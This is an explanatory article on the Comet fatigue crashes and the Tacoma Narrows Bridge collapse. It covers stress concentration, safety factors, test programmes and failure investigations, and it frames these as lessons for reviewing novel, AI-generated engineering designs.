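# Design flaws in new aircraft, bridges and ships that appeared only in service, and what they imply for reviewing AI-generated designs

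## How is a new aircraft, bridge or ship checked before it enters service?

Before a new aircraft, bridge or ship enters service, meaning ordinary use by its operators, people other than its designers usually review whether the design is safe and then approve or refuse it. Most approved structures last for decades without serious trouble, but a few have failed soon after approval because of a physical process that the review had not covered.

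Three well-known cases date from the mid-twentieth century. Two de Havilland Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in flight in 1954, less than two years after the type began carrying passengers. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, collapsed in a moderate wind in 1940, four months after it opened. During the Second World War, some American merchant ships with welded rather than riveted hulls broke in two. Reviewers of AI-generated engineering designs may face a similar problem, since such a design may not closely resemble anything already built.

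### Load, stress and strength

A load is a force on a structure, such as the weight of traffic on a bridge or the air pressure inside an aircraft cabin. Stress is the force per unit area inside the material, measured in pounds per square inch or megapascals (1 MPa is about 145 lb per square inch). A load of 10,000 lb produces a stress of 10,000 lb per square inch in a bar with a cross-section of one square inch, and half that stress in a bar with twice the cross-section.

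Strength is the stress at which a material fails. A metal usually has at least two strengths, because it begins to stretch permanently at one stress and breaks at a higher one. The aluminium alloy of the Comet's skin broke at about 65,000 lb per square inch (450 MPa), according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955).

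Designers make structures able to bear more than the loads they expect. They usually express this reserve as a safety factor, the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the greatest load expected. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can, by calculation, bear twice the greatest load expected. The term goes back at least to an 1858 textbook, according to *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006). The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, sets the factor at 1.5 for large aeroplanes, in the rules that include *CS 25.301 Loads*. If the worst load engineers expect on a wing is 100 tonnes, the wing has to hold 150 tonnes for at least three seconds without failing.

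These figures are not enough, because stress does not spread evenly through a structure. Where a plate has a hole, the force that would have passed through the missing metal goes around the hole, raising the stress at its edge to several times the surrounding level. This small region of high stress is called a stress concentration.

The standard example of stress concentration is a round hole in a very wide plate under tension. MIT's *Isotropic Linear Elastic Stress Concentration* (2004), the notes for a student laboratory, derives the stress along the edge of the hole as σ(1 − 2 cos 2θ), where σ is the stress far from the hole and θ is the angle from the direction of pull. At the two points on the edge at right angles to the pull, θ is 90 degrees, cos 2θ is −1, and the stress is 3σ. A plate under a modest 10,000 lb per square inch therefore has 30,000 at those points. The size of the hole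 makes no difference as long as the plate is much wider. The stress falls to about 1.2σ at a distance of one radius from the edge.

For an oval hole, the peak stress is 1 + 2b/a times the surrounding stress, where b is the hole's half-length across the pull and a is its half-length along the pull. An oval three times as long across the pull as along it multiplies the stress by seven. Sharper ends concentrate stress more, which is why aircraft designers give so much attention to the corners of windows and hatches.

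High stress at the edge of a hole does not necessarily break a plate the first time it is loaded. A ductile metal can stretch a good deal before it breaks, so the metal at the edge stretches slightly and the metal beside it takes up more of the load. The plate can therefore survive a single strong pull but start to crack at the hole after thousands of weaker ones.

### Fatigue, flutter and brittle fracture

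A failure mechanism is a physical process by which a structure fails. The simplest is overload, in which stress exceeds a part's strength and the part breaks or bends out of shape. Each of the three cases involves a different mechanism.

Fatigue is the growth of a crack under repeated loads that the part could bear once. The higher the stress in relation to the strength of the metal, the fewer repetitions the part survives. The technical advisers to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation inquiry explained that steel can bear a low enough repeated load indefinitely, but aluminium alloys in general cannot. They also warned that nominally identical parts can have very different lives under the same loads, which they called "scatter", so one specimen that lasts well is weak evidence that the next will.

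Flutter is a vibration that grows because a structure's own motion draws energy from the air flowing past it. Stiffness, weight, shape and air speed determine whether it starts. Strength has little effect, though a stronger structure may take longer to break apart.

Brittle fracture is a sudden break that runs through metal with almost no stretching, often in cold steel. It depends on the temperature, the quality of the steel and whether the steel already has a crack or other flaw. Steel that stretches a lot before breaking in a warm laboratory may snap in winter at a stress well below its measured strength.

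### A check against a list

For each failure mechanism, the reviewer compares the demand (the load or other condition that the structure will meet) with the capacity (the most it can withstand) and confirms that capacity exceeds demand by a margin. The University of Cambridge's *3D3 Crib 2021* (2021), a set of model answers for engineering students, gives the rule that the design load must not be greater than the design resistance. Since both vary, engineers use a load from the high end of its range and a resistance from the low end, rather than averages, so that the chance of failure is acceptably small. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, a handbook chapter, points out that absolute safety would take infinite resources.

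*Principles of limit state design*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), describes a more formal method. Engineers judge a structure against a specified set of "limit states", the boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable conditions. For each limit state, they write a function of the loads, materials and dimensions that falls below zero when the structure fails. In the simplest case, the function is strength minus stress. A structure that can fail in several ways needs several functions.

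The committee's list of conditions that can end a structure's useful life includes overturning, rupture, fatigue, instability and a sudden change from one structural form to another. It does not include flutter or brittle fracture by name. An engineer could class flutter as instability and brittle fracture as rupture, but would write the equations for them only if they already had them in mind.

The list for aircraft is much longer, though most of it consists of loads rather than mechanisms. The structural part of the US rules for large aeroplanes had 69 sections in July 2026, going by eCFR's *Title 14*, the online text of the federal aviation regulations. They cover specific events such as landing on one set of wheels, reversing the rudder and lifting the aircraft on jacks. One section deals with fatigue, while flutter is covered under a separate heading elsewhere.

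The check covers only the mechanisms on the list, so a structure can still fail through one that is missing, even if every comparison is correct.

A safety margin against one failure mechanism also may not protect against another. If a designer replaces the steel in a bridge girder with a grade twice as strong and keeps the dimensions the same, the margin against overload doubles. The bridge is no safer against flutter, though, because all structural steels stretch about equally under a given stress, so its stiffness hardly changes. If the designer instead makes the stronger girder more slender to save money, the bridge becomes more flexible and may be less safe against flutter than before.

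Hansson makes the same point about safety factors in general. A factor typically guards against one failure mechanism, so a part may need one factor for permanent deformation and another for fatigue. The encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* recommends a factor for every mechanism that can occur, which is sound advice but assumes that the designer knows them all.

Hansson also reports the counterargument that, in standard accounts of structural mechanics, safety factors compensate for "possibly unknown failure mechanisms", as well as unexpectedly high loads, poor materials, imperfect theory and human error. This is partly right, because thicker metal lowers the stress everywhere, and lower stress slows fatigue even if nobody thought about fatigue. But a safety factor protects against an unknown mechanism only if that mechanism happens to depend on the same quantity as the known one, and nobody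 can calculate beforehand how much protection it will give.

Lifeboats offer another kind of protection, one that does not depend on the list, because they help whatever sinks the ship. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who has convincing calculations that a new ship cannot sink and an economic analysis showing that lifeboats would waste money. Hansson would keep the lifeboats because the calculations may be wrong. Passengers have nothing comparable if an airliner's cabin bursts at 35,000 feet, so much more depends on the judgement made before the aircraft enters service.

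### What reviewers have besides calculation

The oldest resource for checking a new design is precedent, the range of sizes, materials, loads and shapes in which earlier designs have succeeded. Engineering codes are largely a record of precedent. They collect formulas and limits that have worked, so a designer who stays within them benefits from that experience.

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, lets an aircraft manufacturer prove a structure's strength by analysis alone only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for structures of that kind. Otherwise the manufacturer has to run tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.307-1*, takes the same position. EASA's guidance sorts structures into new, similar to a tested design, and nearly identical to one. A new structure typically needs tests up to the full required load, but analysis and earlier test results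 can be enough for a nearly identical one. The manufacturer has to justify any label other than "new" by comparing factors such as loads, stresses, materials and geometry.

The check therefore depends heavily on the judgement that two designs are alike. The designs can match on every feature the engineers compare but differ on one that nobody thought relevant.

Tests of parts come next. Engineers may load a single joint until it breaks, then a wing panel, then a whole wing. Small tests are cheap enough to repeat, but the specimen may have stiffer supports or better workmanship than the finished product. The specimen in any test, small or large, is called the test article, and engineers have to keep in mind how it differs from what enters service. De Havilland's engineers knew this. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report observed that every test is to some extent a compromise,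 because a laboratory can seldom reproduce service conditions completely and engineers often do not know them accurately.

Tests of whole structures remove some of these doubts. An aircraft manufacturer that expects to sell hundreds of aeroplanes can afford to sacrifice one or two. But a fatigue test on a complete airframe takes a long time, so EASA's *CS 25.571 Damage tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure* allows approval before the test is finished if the agency has accepted a plan for completing it and the manufacturer has shown that at least one year of operation will be safe. For flutter, *Aeroelastic stability requirements*, CustomsMobile's copy of the US rule, lists analysis, wind tunnel tests, ground vibration tests and flight tests as methods that manufacturers can use.

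A bridge, by contrast, is usually one of a kind. Engineers can test samples of its steel and scale models of its shape, but they have no full-size copy that they can load until it breaks.

Trial use is the last check before service. Airlines fly a new type without paying passengers, and shipyards take a new ship to sea before they hand it over. These trials are good at exposing faults that appear quickly, for example in engines or steering, but much worse at exposing faults that build up slowly or need rare conditions. The first Comet to carry fare-paying passengers had flown 339 hours by then, and its makers hoped that the cabin would last for 10,000 flights. Rare loads are also hard to produce on purpose. EASA does not require flight tests of gust loads, because a pilot cannot produce a gust of a given speed, and its guidance puts the loads reached in flight measurements at no more than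 about 80 per cent of the greatest load expected in service.

### Who gave the approval

In Britain in the early 1950s, an airliner needed a certificate of airworthiness from the government, which acted on the advice of the Air Registration Board. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report, the board was a company set up in 1937, with 18 members: four each from the aircraft operators, the manufacturers and the insurers, two appointed by the minister, and four co-opted from other aviation interests. It had a technical staff of about 125, of whom about 84 did inspection work.

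The board wrote the technical requirements and investigated each new type. It often asked for more than the published minimum when a type was new, and it sometimes accepted less if satisfied that safety did not suffer. It supervised the manufacturers' inspectors but left the detailed inspection of parts to them. At the Comet inquiry, some critics wanted all inspectors to answer to the board. The court disagreed because it held that responsibility for quality must rest with the producer.

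American bridges had no equivalent of the board. Public authorities hired engineers to design their bridges. In the 1930s many large projects depended on federal loans or grants, and the lending agencies hired independent consulting engineers to examine the plans before releasing the money.

Ships were checked by classification societies, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register in London and the American Bureau of Shipping in New York. The societies published rules for building hulls, approved plans and sent surveyors to the steelworks and shipyards. A ship that satisfied them received a "class", which insurers relied on.

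These reviewers had different employers and powers, but all of them relied heavily on precedent. If a design resembled its predecessors, a reviewer could be fairly confident that it was as safe as they were. It is harder to judge how much an approval means when a design goes beyond precedent. De Havilland's engineers knew that the Comet went beyond it, and they tested its cabin to higher pressures than any country's rules required.

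## Why did the Comet pass its tests and then break up in flight?

The Comet broke up because its cabin cracked from fatigue after roughly 1,000 flights. It passed its tests because the one cabin section de Havilland tested for fatigue lasted 18,000 loadings. The company had earlier used the same section for a strength test, which stretched the metal at the window corners and made it much slower to crack than the metal in the airliners. De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew this could happen but judged that 18,000 loadings gave a large enough safety margin.

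### A thin cabin at high pressure

To carry a useful load over a useful distance, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners flew. Passengers cannot breathe properly at that height, so the cabin pressure had to be much higher than the pressure outside. The pressure difference, which the engineers called P, was 8.25 lb per square inch (57 kPa), about 50 per cent above general practice according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report. The structure also had to be as light as possible.

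Internal pressure stretches a cabin around its circumference. In a thin cylinder, this stress equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the skin thickness. The Comet's cabin had a radius of about 61.5 inches, and its skin was 0.028 inches thick in most places and 0.036 inches beside the windows. This gives a stress of about 18,000 lb per square inch in most of the skin and 14,000 beside the windows (125 and 97 MPa). The true stresses were lower because the frames and stiffeners inside the skin took some of the load. The alloy broke at about 65,000 lb per square inch, so the plain skin had a large reserve of strength.

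Stress concentrated at the corners of the Comet's windows, hatches and doors. De Havilland's engineers calculated an average stress of about 28,000 lb per square inch over a strip two or three inches wide near a window corner. They did not trust any calculation to give the peak stress at the edge, so they relied on tests.

British rules required a cabin to hold 1⅓ times its working pressure (P) without permanent stretching, and to be strong enough for 2P. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for 2½P and tested it to 2P, partly because it feared that a window or door might burst and partly to guard against fatigue. Its engineers believed that a cabin that came through 2P undamaged would not fail by fatigue in service, and the Air Registration Board and other experts agreed.

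There was some logic in this belief. If a cabin survives 2P, the stress at P ought to be no more than half the strength of the metal, and a part loaded to less than half its strength can usually take a great many repetitions. The argument failed for the Comet because the metal at its window corners could survive 2P even though the stress there at P was well over half the metal's strength.

### Eighteen thousand loadings

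De Havilland built two cabin sections for testing. The front section was 26 feet long and had typical windows, hatches and a door. The other was 24 feet long and came from the middle of the aircraft, above the wing. Engineers loaded the front section about 30 times to pressures between P and 2P, reaching 2P twice. They also loaded it 2,000 times to slightly more than P. They did this to show that the cabin was sound as a pressure vessel, not to test it for fatigue.

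Until about the middle of 1952, when the Comet was already in service, neither the company nor the regulators realised that a pressure cabin might need more protection against fatigue than the strength rules gave. They were focused on wings, because gusts had caused early wing failures in some transport aircraft. Then a government committee on military aircraft, whose members included de Havilland's chief structural engineer, Robert Harper, drafted a requirement for 10,000 loadings at 1¼P. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed 15,000 loadings at 1¼P for civil aircraft. The number of loadings was meant to cover the life of the aircraft, and the extra quarter of pressure was meant to cover scatter between cabins.

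In July 1953 De Havilland resumed testing its front fuselage section and applied the normal cabin pressure, P, about 16,000 times. By September the section had been loaded 18,000 times, including 2,000 in earlier tests. The skin then failed by fatigue at the corner of a window, starting from a small defect. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* gives a figure of 16,000, which counts only the 1953 loadings.

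When this second series began, no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights, and the company expected the cabin to last for 10,000, so a life of 18,000 seemed more than enough. The test had correctly shown the engineers that a Comet cabin would eventually crack from fatigue at a window corner, but they expected this to happen later than it did.

The test also fell short of the board's proposal because de Havilland applied P rather than 1¼P. The section had taken more loadings than the proposal required, but without the extra pressure meant to cover scatter.

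### The first crash

On 10 January 1954 a British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) Comet left Rome for London and broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights. BOAC stopped its Comet passenger services, and a meeting the next day set up a committee under Charles Abell, a BOAC engineering manager, with members from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board.

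The Abell Committee worked from a list of possible causes:

- flutter of the control surfaces
- failure of the main structure in a gust
- faults in the flying controls
- fatigue, especially in the wing
- sudden loss of cabin pressure
- fire or other trouble in the engines

The committee listed both fatigue and cabin failure as possible causes but did not connect them. It considered fatigue mainly in the wing, partly because cracks had just appeared in the wing of a prototype under test after the equivalent of about 6,700 flying hours. Abell thought the wing much more likely to suffer fatigue because gusts load it many times in a flight, while the cabin goes through one large pressure cycle. The committee's main concerns about the cabin bursting were defective window panels and damage from things such as loading steps. Harper and the chief designer, Ronald Bishop, still thought that the 18,000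 loadings had removed any doubt about cabin fatigue.

By the end of its work, the committee still thought fire was the most likely cause. It ordered a large number of modifications, including steel plate around parts of the engines in case a turbine blade broke, though no such engine had ever lost one. Lord Brabazon, the chairman of the Air Registration Board, told the minister that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The Air Safety Board, a separate group of advisers, noted that the Elba crash might share a cause with the loss of another Comet in a violent storm near Calcutta in May 1953, but still recommended that flights resume.

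Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March 1954. On 8 April another broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. It had made only 900 pressurised flights. BOAC grounded its Comets again, and four days later the government announced that it had withdrawn the type's certificate of airworthiness.

Both aircraft had passed a pressure test to 11 lb per square inch, or 1⅓P, while in service. Engineers tested the Elba aircraft in November 1953, after repairing a door, and the Naples aircraft on 15 February 1954, less than eight weeks before it crashed.

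### The water tank

The government then gave the whole problem to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research centre at Farnborough. The director, Arnold Hall, noticed that both aircraft had broken up as they neared the top of their climb out of Rome, and that the modifications made after Elba seemed to rule out many other causes. On 18 April he decided to test a complete cabin under repeated pressure.

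The establishment used a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. Engineers put its cabin in a tank, filled both with water, then pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. If they had used air, a failure would have been like a 500 lb bomb exploding and would have destroyed the evidence. Water hardly compresses, so it releases little energy when the skin splits. The water outside the cabin also kept the weight of the water inside from distorting it. Hydraulic rams meanwhile bent the wings to imitate gusts. About once every 1,000 simulated flights, the engineers raised the pressure to 1⅓P.

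The cabin burst after about 1,830 simulated flights, which brought its total to 3,060. The crack had begun at the corner of an escape hatch. Algae in the water had stained part of the broken edge, which showed that the crack had been open for several loadings before it spread rapidly. Percy Walker, head of the establishment's structures department, suggested that the 3,060 flights might equal about 2,500 in service, because the test left out some of the smaller loads of real flying, such as engine vibration.

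A burst in a test tank showed that Comet cabins could fail early, but the proof that the cabin of the Comet lost off Elba had burst in the air came from its wreckage. Scratches and paint on the wings matched pieces of the cabin wall, so the cabin must have burst while the wings were still attached. In August 1954 searchers recovered a piece of the cabin roof with two small windows for radio direction-finding aerials. The first split had run along the top of the cabin through the corners of these windows, and the metal at one bolt hole showed signs of fatigue.

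The Naples aircraft lay under more than 3,000 feet of water, and almost none of it could be recovered. The court therefore said only that the same cause was "at least possible".

The four cabins gave very different results:

| Cabin | Highest test pressure | Pressure cycles | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front section | 2P | 18,000 | Corner of a cabin window |
| Aircraft in the water tank | 1⅓P | 3,060 | Corner of an escape hatch |
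| Elba aircraft | 1⅓P | 1,290 | Near a roof aerial window |
| Naples aircraft | 1⅓P | 900 | Unknown |

### How a strength test lengthened the fatigue life

After the tank failure, the establishment's engineers fixed strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, close to the corners of the windows. The readings implied a stress of about 43,000 lb per square inch (297 MPa) at the edge of the skin at pressure P. Other loads in flight added about 2,700, bringing the total to 70 per cent of the metal's strength. De Havilland's figure of 28,000 is consistent with this because it was an average over two or three inches, not the peak at the edge. Fatigue cracks start where the stress is highest, so an average was little use for predicting them.

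De Havilland doubted the measurement. If the stress at the edge was 43,000 psi at normal cabin pressure (P), it would have been 86,000 psi at 2P, about 30 per cent more than the metal could bear. Yet the front section had held 2P twice.

The three technical advisers to the court explained the apparent contradiction. Doubling the pressure doubles the stress only while the metal is elastic, meaning it springs back when the load comes off. The specification for the Comet's skin required that permanent stretching begin at no less than about 45,000 lb per square inch. As the pressure rose towards 2P, the metal at the edge therefore stretched permanently and passed part of the load to the metal beside it. The stress at the edge stayed between 45,000 and 65,000 and never came near 86,000.

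When the engineers let the pressure out, most of the skin sprang back to its original size, but the strip at the edge was now slightly too long, so the surrounding metal squeezed it. If the metal springs back elastically, releasing 2P lowers the stress at the edge by roughly 86,000, which turns a tension of 45,000 to 65,000 into a compression of 41,000 to 21,000. The next loading to P adds 43,000, so the edge reaches a tension of only 2,000 to 22,000, compared with 43,000 in a new cabin.

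The stress still swings by 43,000 on every flight, but much of the swing is now in compression. A fatigue crack grows when tension pulls it open, and compression holds it shut.

The 2P test therefore misled the engineers twice. Because the metal yielded, the cabin could survive 2P even if the stress at the window corners was dangerously high. The yielding then protected those corners in the later fatigue test. The airliners had been tested only to 1⅓P, so they gained much less protection.

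Later accounts describe the effect a little differently. The FAA emphasises that the overload "cold-worked" the metal, changing its properties, while *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (Withey, 2019) suggests that it probably deformed any existing cracks and made them less harmful. All of these changes would lengthen the life of the section. The court called the effect "at any rate a partial explanation" and noted that there could be no direct proof.

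The test results also call for caution because the test section differed from a real cabin in other ways. De Havilland had closed its open end with a stiff bulkhead close to the critical windows. The bulkhead would have changed the stress around them, though the advisers could not tell whether it made the structure stronger or weaker. The section also lacked some of its windows. The company's tests of separate window panels had a similar weakness, because engineers mounted each panel on a stiff steel box rather than in a flexible cabin. One panel held nearly 20 lb per square inch, but this reassuring result was difficult to apply to an aircraft.

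A test of a complete cabin includes effects that designers may leave out of their calculations. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) cites a later analysis showing that the skin near the openings also bent outwards, which made the stress significantly higher on its inner surface, while the strain gauges were on the outside. No designer of the period would have included this bending in the calculations, but it was present in the tank test.

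### How much can one test tell?

Even without the earlier overload, the front section was only one specimen. Based on the court's advisers' estimate of how much fatigue life varies at high stress, the longest-lived of a large group of identical cabins might last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived.

If lives scatter by 9 to 1 and the front section was the best of its group, its life of 18,000 flights would imply that the worst cabin might fail at about 2,000. That is far below the 10,000 flights de Havilland wanted, but no Comet had made more than 800 when the company began its 1953 test series. On scatter alone, the company had some grounds for thinking the fleet was safe for the time being. But the Elba aircraft failed at a fourteenth of the section's life, and the Naples aircraft, if fatigue destroyed it too, at a twentieth. Scatter of 9 to 1 is not enough to explain those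 ratios, which is further evidence that the section was unrepresentative.

The lives of the three complete aircraft were much more consistent, at 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights, a range of about 3.4 to 1. Walker told the court that this spread was unsurprising for nominally identical structures under high stress.

Walter Tye, the chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board, accepted that the cabin had burst but doubted that fatigue was the reason. If 3,000 flights was a fair average life, it seemed unlikely that two aircraft would both fail at about 1,000. But the aircraft tested in the tank might have been stronger than average. Tye could not suggest another cause, and he agreed that fatigue was the most probable explanation if investigators had confidently eliminated all the others. The court followed that reasoning and rejected the one rival theory, from the propeller maker Bruno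 Jablonsky, who blamed the glue that held the stiffeners to the skin.

*Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes a later test that bears on Tye's point. Another Comet cabin was tested until it had gone through 11,319 pressure cycles, including 747 in service. The first crack was seen at 5,248 cycles, and cracks were eventually found at 16 corners of windows and escape hatches. There were none at the roof aerial windows, the part that failed at Elba after 1,290 flights, although this cabin had gone through almost nine times as many cycles.

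This comparison makes the Elba aircraft look somewhat worse than it was, because the later test applied pressure but no wing loads. Atkinson and colleagues noted that cracks had grown about four times as fast in the 1954 tank test, which included wing loads. Still, such a large gap suggests that something was wrong with the Elba aircraft in particular.

### Were the square windows to blame?

Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* (2017) reports that the Elba fracture began at a roof aerial window and the fracture in the tank test began at an escape hatch. Nobody ever found the origin of the Naples fracture. Many accounts attribute the crashes to the Comet's square passenger windows, but neither known fracture began at one, and those windows had rounded corners with a three-inch radius.

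The court thought the Elba crack had probably started at the edge of a countersunk bolt hole, which is widened at the surface so the bolt head sits flush. Withey examined a replica of the broken surface under an electron microscope and found signs of a manufacturing defect about 1.5 mm long at the hole. The hole was about 90 mm from the window, where a reinforcing plate covered the skin, so inspectors could not have seen the crack as it grew.

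Withey then used a modern formula to estimate how long such a defect would take to destroy the cabin. The formula, which Paris and Erdogan published in 1963, gives the growth of a crack in each cycle:

da/dN = A(ΔK)^m, where ΔK = Δσ√(πa)

Here a is the length of the crack, N is the number of cycles, and Δσ is the change in stress during a cycle. A and m are constants for the material. Withey used crack measurements from the two tank tests to estimate m at about 5. A longer crack has a larger ΔK and so grows faster, which is why fatigue can go unnoticed for a long time while the crack is short.

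Withey calculated a life of 1,272 flights for a 1.5 mm crack growing to 165 mm under a stress of 128 MPa, compared with the 1,290 flights the aircraft had made.

The agreement to within 18 flights is partly luck, because with m at 5 the predicted life varies inversely with the fifth power of the stress. The prediction used 128 MPa, a calculated value for plain skin, whereas the establishment measured a general stress of about 69 MPa. Putting 69 MPa into the same formula gives about 28,000 flights. The true stress near the window was probably above 69 MPa.

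The formula is more useful for estimating the effect of a small defect. At the same stress, a starting crack of 0.35 mm instead of 1.5 mm would make the predicted life about nine times as long, so a difference of about a millimetre in a hidden hole is enough to produce the scatter that the advisers described.

It also explains why the Elba aircraft passed its pressure test in November 1953, roughly 170 flights before it crashed. By Withey's figures, the crack would have been only about 6 mm long at the time, far too short to burst the cabin even at 1⅓P. In the tank, Atkinson and colleagues also found that a crack of about a quarter of an inch (6 mm) had already used up about 90 per cent of its life.

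The window corners were still dangerous. The court held that the fundamental cause was the high stress around all the openings, which left the structure unable to tolerate small local faults such as the bolt hole. Atkinson and colleagues found that cracks began at rivet holes near the corners, where the general stress was about half that at the edge but the hole could multiply it by perhaps three. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows that the cabin of the next version still cracked from rivet holes in fatigue tests, even though its windows were rounded.

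### Was anyone at fault?

The court found no one negligent. It held that de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice, and that the minister had been properly advised to let flights resume after Elba. At that point only one Comet had crashed without explanation, and neither Britain nor other countries normally grounded a whole type for that.

The most difficult question was about the reuse of the front section. Hall suggested to the court that the earlier overload might have prolonged the section's life. Harper replied that he had known of this possibility in 1953, but that the company could accept the result because 18,000 loadings amply covered the flying done by then and in the immediate future. The court thought this reasonable "in the then state of knowledge".

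The finding is defensible but generous. Engineers mostly met fatigue in parts such as engine shafts, which fail after millions of cycles at low stress, so failure after a few thousand cycles at high stress was unfamiliar. But the court's own advisers wrote that the principles of designing against fatigue were simple and widely known, and one of those principles was to test several specimens. De Havilland had only one, and Harper had no measurement of how much the overload had lengthened its fatigue life. With hindsight, the FAA calls the decision to reuse the section a "significant misstep".

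The Air Registration Board's proposal of June 1953, for 15,000 loadings to 1¼P, might have exposed the problem. If fatigue life falls roughly with the fifth power of stress, as in Withey's formula, then loading to 1¼P uses up life about three times as fast as loading to P. The front section would have failed after about 6,000 loadings rather than 18,000. This is only an estimate, because the formula describes how a crack grows and not how long it takes to start.

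### The rule that followed

In July 1956 the British requirements for pressure cabins changed to demand a repeated loading test on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". The new rule corrected two faults in the 1953 test, which had used an incomplete cabin that had already been through a strength test. By then the Air Registration Board had said it would need at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. Bent, in *Testing the Comet*, a letter to an engineering magazine, says modern test programmes still use two airframes because of the Comet.

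An unused cabin is still only one specimen, however, and the court accepted that testing a large number of them was virtually impracticable. It dealt with scatter mainly by calling for lower stress. De Havilland agreed to use thicker skin and to strengthen and redesign the windows and other openings, so that a badly made hole or a small crack would no longer be dangerous. By Withey's formula, reducing the stress by a quarter makes a crack take about four times as long to grow. The extra metal made the modified Comet 1 too heavy to be profitable as an airliner, and the Comet did not return to regular passenger service until October 1958, as the larger Comet 4. Other manufacturers had meanwhile turned to fail-safe design, which aims to keep a structure safe even after part of it has cracked.

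## Why did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse in a moderate wind?

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed because its deck began to twist in a wind of about 42 mph (68 km/h), and the twisting drew more energy from the wind until the deck broke up. The designer had allowed for a 120 mph wind but treated it as a steady sideways push, which the bridge could resist safely. The calculation left out the forces that arise when a deck moves in the wind. Unlike de Havilland, the bridge's designers had no full-size specimen that might have exposed the omission.

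### A shallow girder for a long span

In a suspension bridge, two main cables run over tall towers to anchorages on each shore, and vertical cables called hangers connect them to the deck and hold it up. The main cables change shape when the load moves. A heavy truck a quarter of the way across pulls the cables down at that point and makes them rise elsewhere, and the deck moves with them. To limit this movement, engineers stiffen each side of the deck with a truss (an open framework of steel bars) or a plate girder (a solid steel wall).

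Early calculations assumed that the cables kept their original shape under traffic, so the truss or girder had to resist all of the distortion. The more accurate deflection theory takes account of the fact that a cable pulled out of its curve pulls back. The pull depends on the tension in the cable, which comes mainly from the weight of the bridge itself. A simplified version, which leaves out the extra tension that traffic adds, is:

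p = EI w'''' − H w''

Here p is the traffic load per foot of span, w is the distance the deck sinks, EI is the stiffness of the girders and H is the tension in the cables. Each dash marks a rate of change along the span. The first term is the girders' resistance and the second is the cables' resistance. If the deck bends into n half-waves over a span of length L, the girders supply n²π²EI/(HL²) times as much resistance as the cables.

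This ratio was very small at Tacoma. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (Arioli and Gazzola, 2015), a mathematical study of the collapse, lists the bridge's stiffness, tension and dimensions, which give a ratio of about 0.015 when one half of the span sinks and the other half rises. A girder ten times as stiff would have raised it only to about 0.15. Since L² is in the denominator, the girders matter less as the span gets longer, so an engineer who considered only traffic could reasonably conclude that a long bridge did not need deep girders.

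Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had designed the bridge with trusses 25 feet deep, at a cost of about $11 million. Leon Moisseiff, a New York consulting engineer and a leading user of the deflection theory, replaced the trusses with plate girders 8 feet deep and cut the cost to $6.4 million. Moisseiff also recommended the length of the main span, according to the American Association of Physics Teachers.

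In 1933 Moisseiff and a colleague, Frederick Lienhard, also published an extension of the deflection theory to sideways loads. When a steady wind pushes the deck sideways, the hangers lean and the weight of the deck pulls it back, as with a pendulum. If a hanger is 100 feet long and its lower end is a foot out of line, it passes about 1 per cent of its load sideways to the cable. For the Tacoma deck, which weighed about 4,800 lb per foot, this would be 48 lb per foot. The pressure of a 42 mph wind on an 8-foot girder is only about 36 lb per foot, before allowing for suction on the sheltered side. Moisseiff and Lienhard calculated that the cables could take up to half of the steady wind load on a long bridge, so the deck needed less steel to resist it.

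The theory was sound for steady loads, and engineers still use it, but wind also lifts and twists a deck. *Aerodynamic stability of bridges* (1950), a thesis from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, notes that for many years engineers designed bridges for horizontal wind pressure and overlooked both effects. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by Washington State's transport department (WSDOT), calls this a "blind spot" among the small group of engineers who designed the great suspension bridges, although wind had wrecked several lighter ones in the nineteenth century.

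The finished design went well beyond precedent. Its 2,800-foot main span was 350 times the depth of its girders and 72 times its 39-foot width. The same ratios for the Golden Gate Bridge, which opened in 1937, are 168 and 47, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2018). The Golden Gate's centre span weighed about 3.5 times as much per foot. Moisseiff was therefore applying the deflection theory, which relies on weight to hold a bridge steady, to an unusually light bridge.

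The Golden Gate Bridge was not a very safe precedent either. Scanlan's *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (2002) reports that a model of a section of its deck later proved strongly unstable in twisting when tested in a wind tunnel. The bridge's owners added a second horizontal truss in about 1955, but Scanlan, an engineer who spent decades studying bridge flutter, still rated its stability as only marginally acceptable.

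### Four months of galloping

Workers noticed the deck moving up and down while they were still building it, and the bridge became known as "Galloping Gertie". After it opened on 1 July 1940, drivers sometimes saw the cars ahead sink out of sight and reappear. Observers once recorded 48-inch waves, at 16 cycles a minute, in a wind of only 3 to 4 mph, but at other times the deck lay still in winds of up to 35 mph.

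The probable cause was vortex shedding. Air flowing past a blunt object breaks into swirls, or vortices, which leave the upper and lower sides alternately, and each vortex gives the object a small push. If the pushes come at close to one of the object's natural frequencies, the rates at which it tends to vibrate if disturbed, the object starts to move and its motion keeps the vortices in step. The motion is limited, however, because larger movements upset the conditions that produced it.

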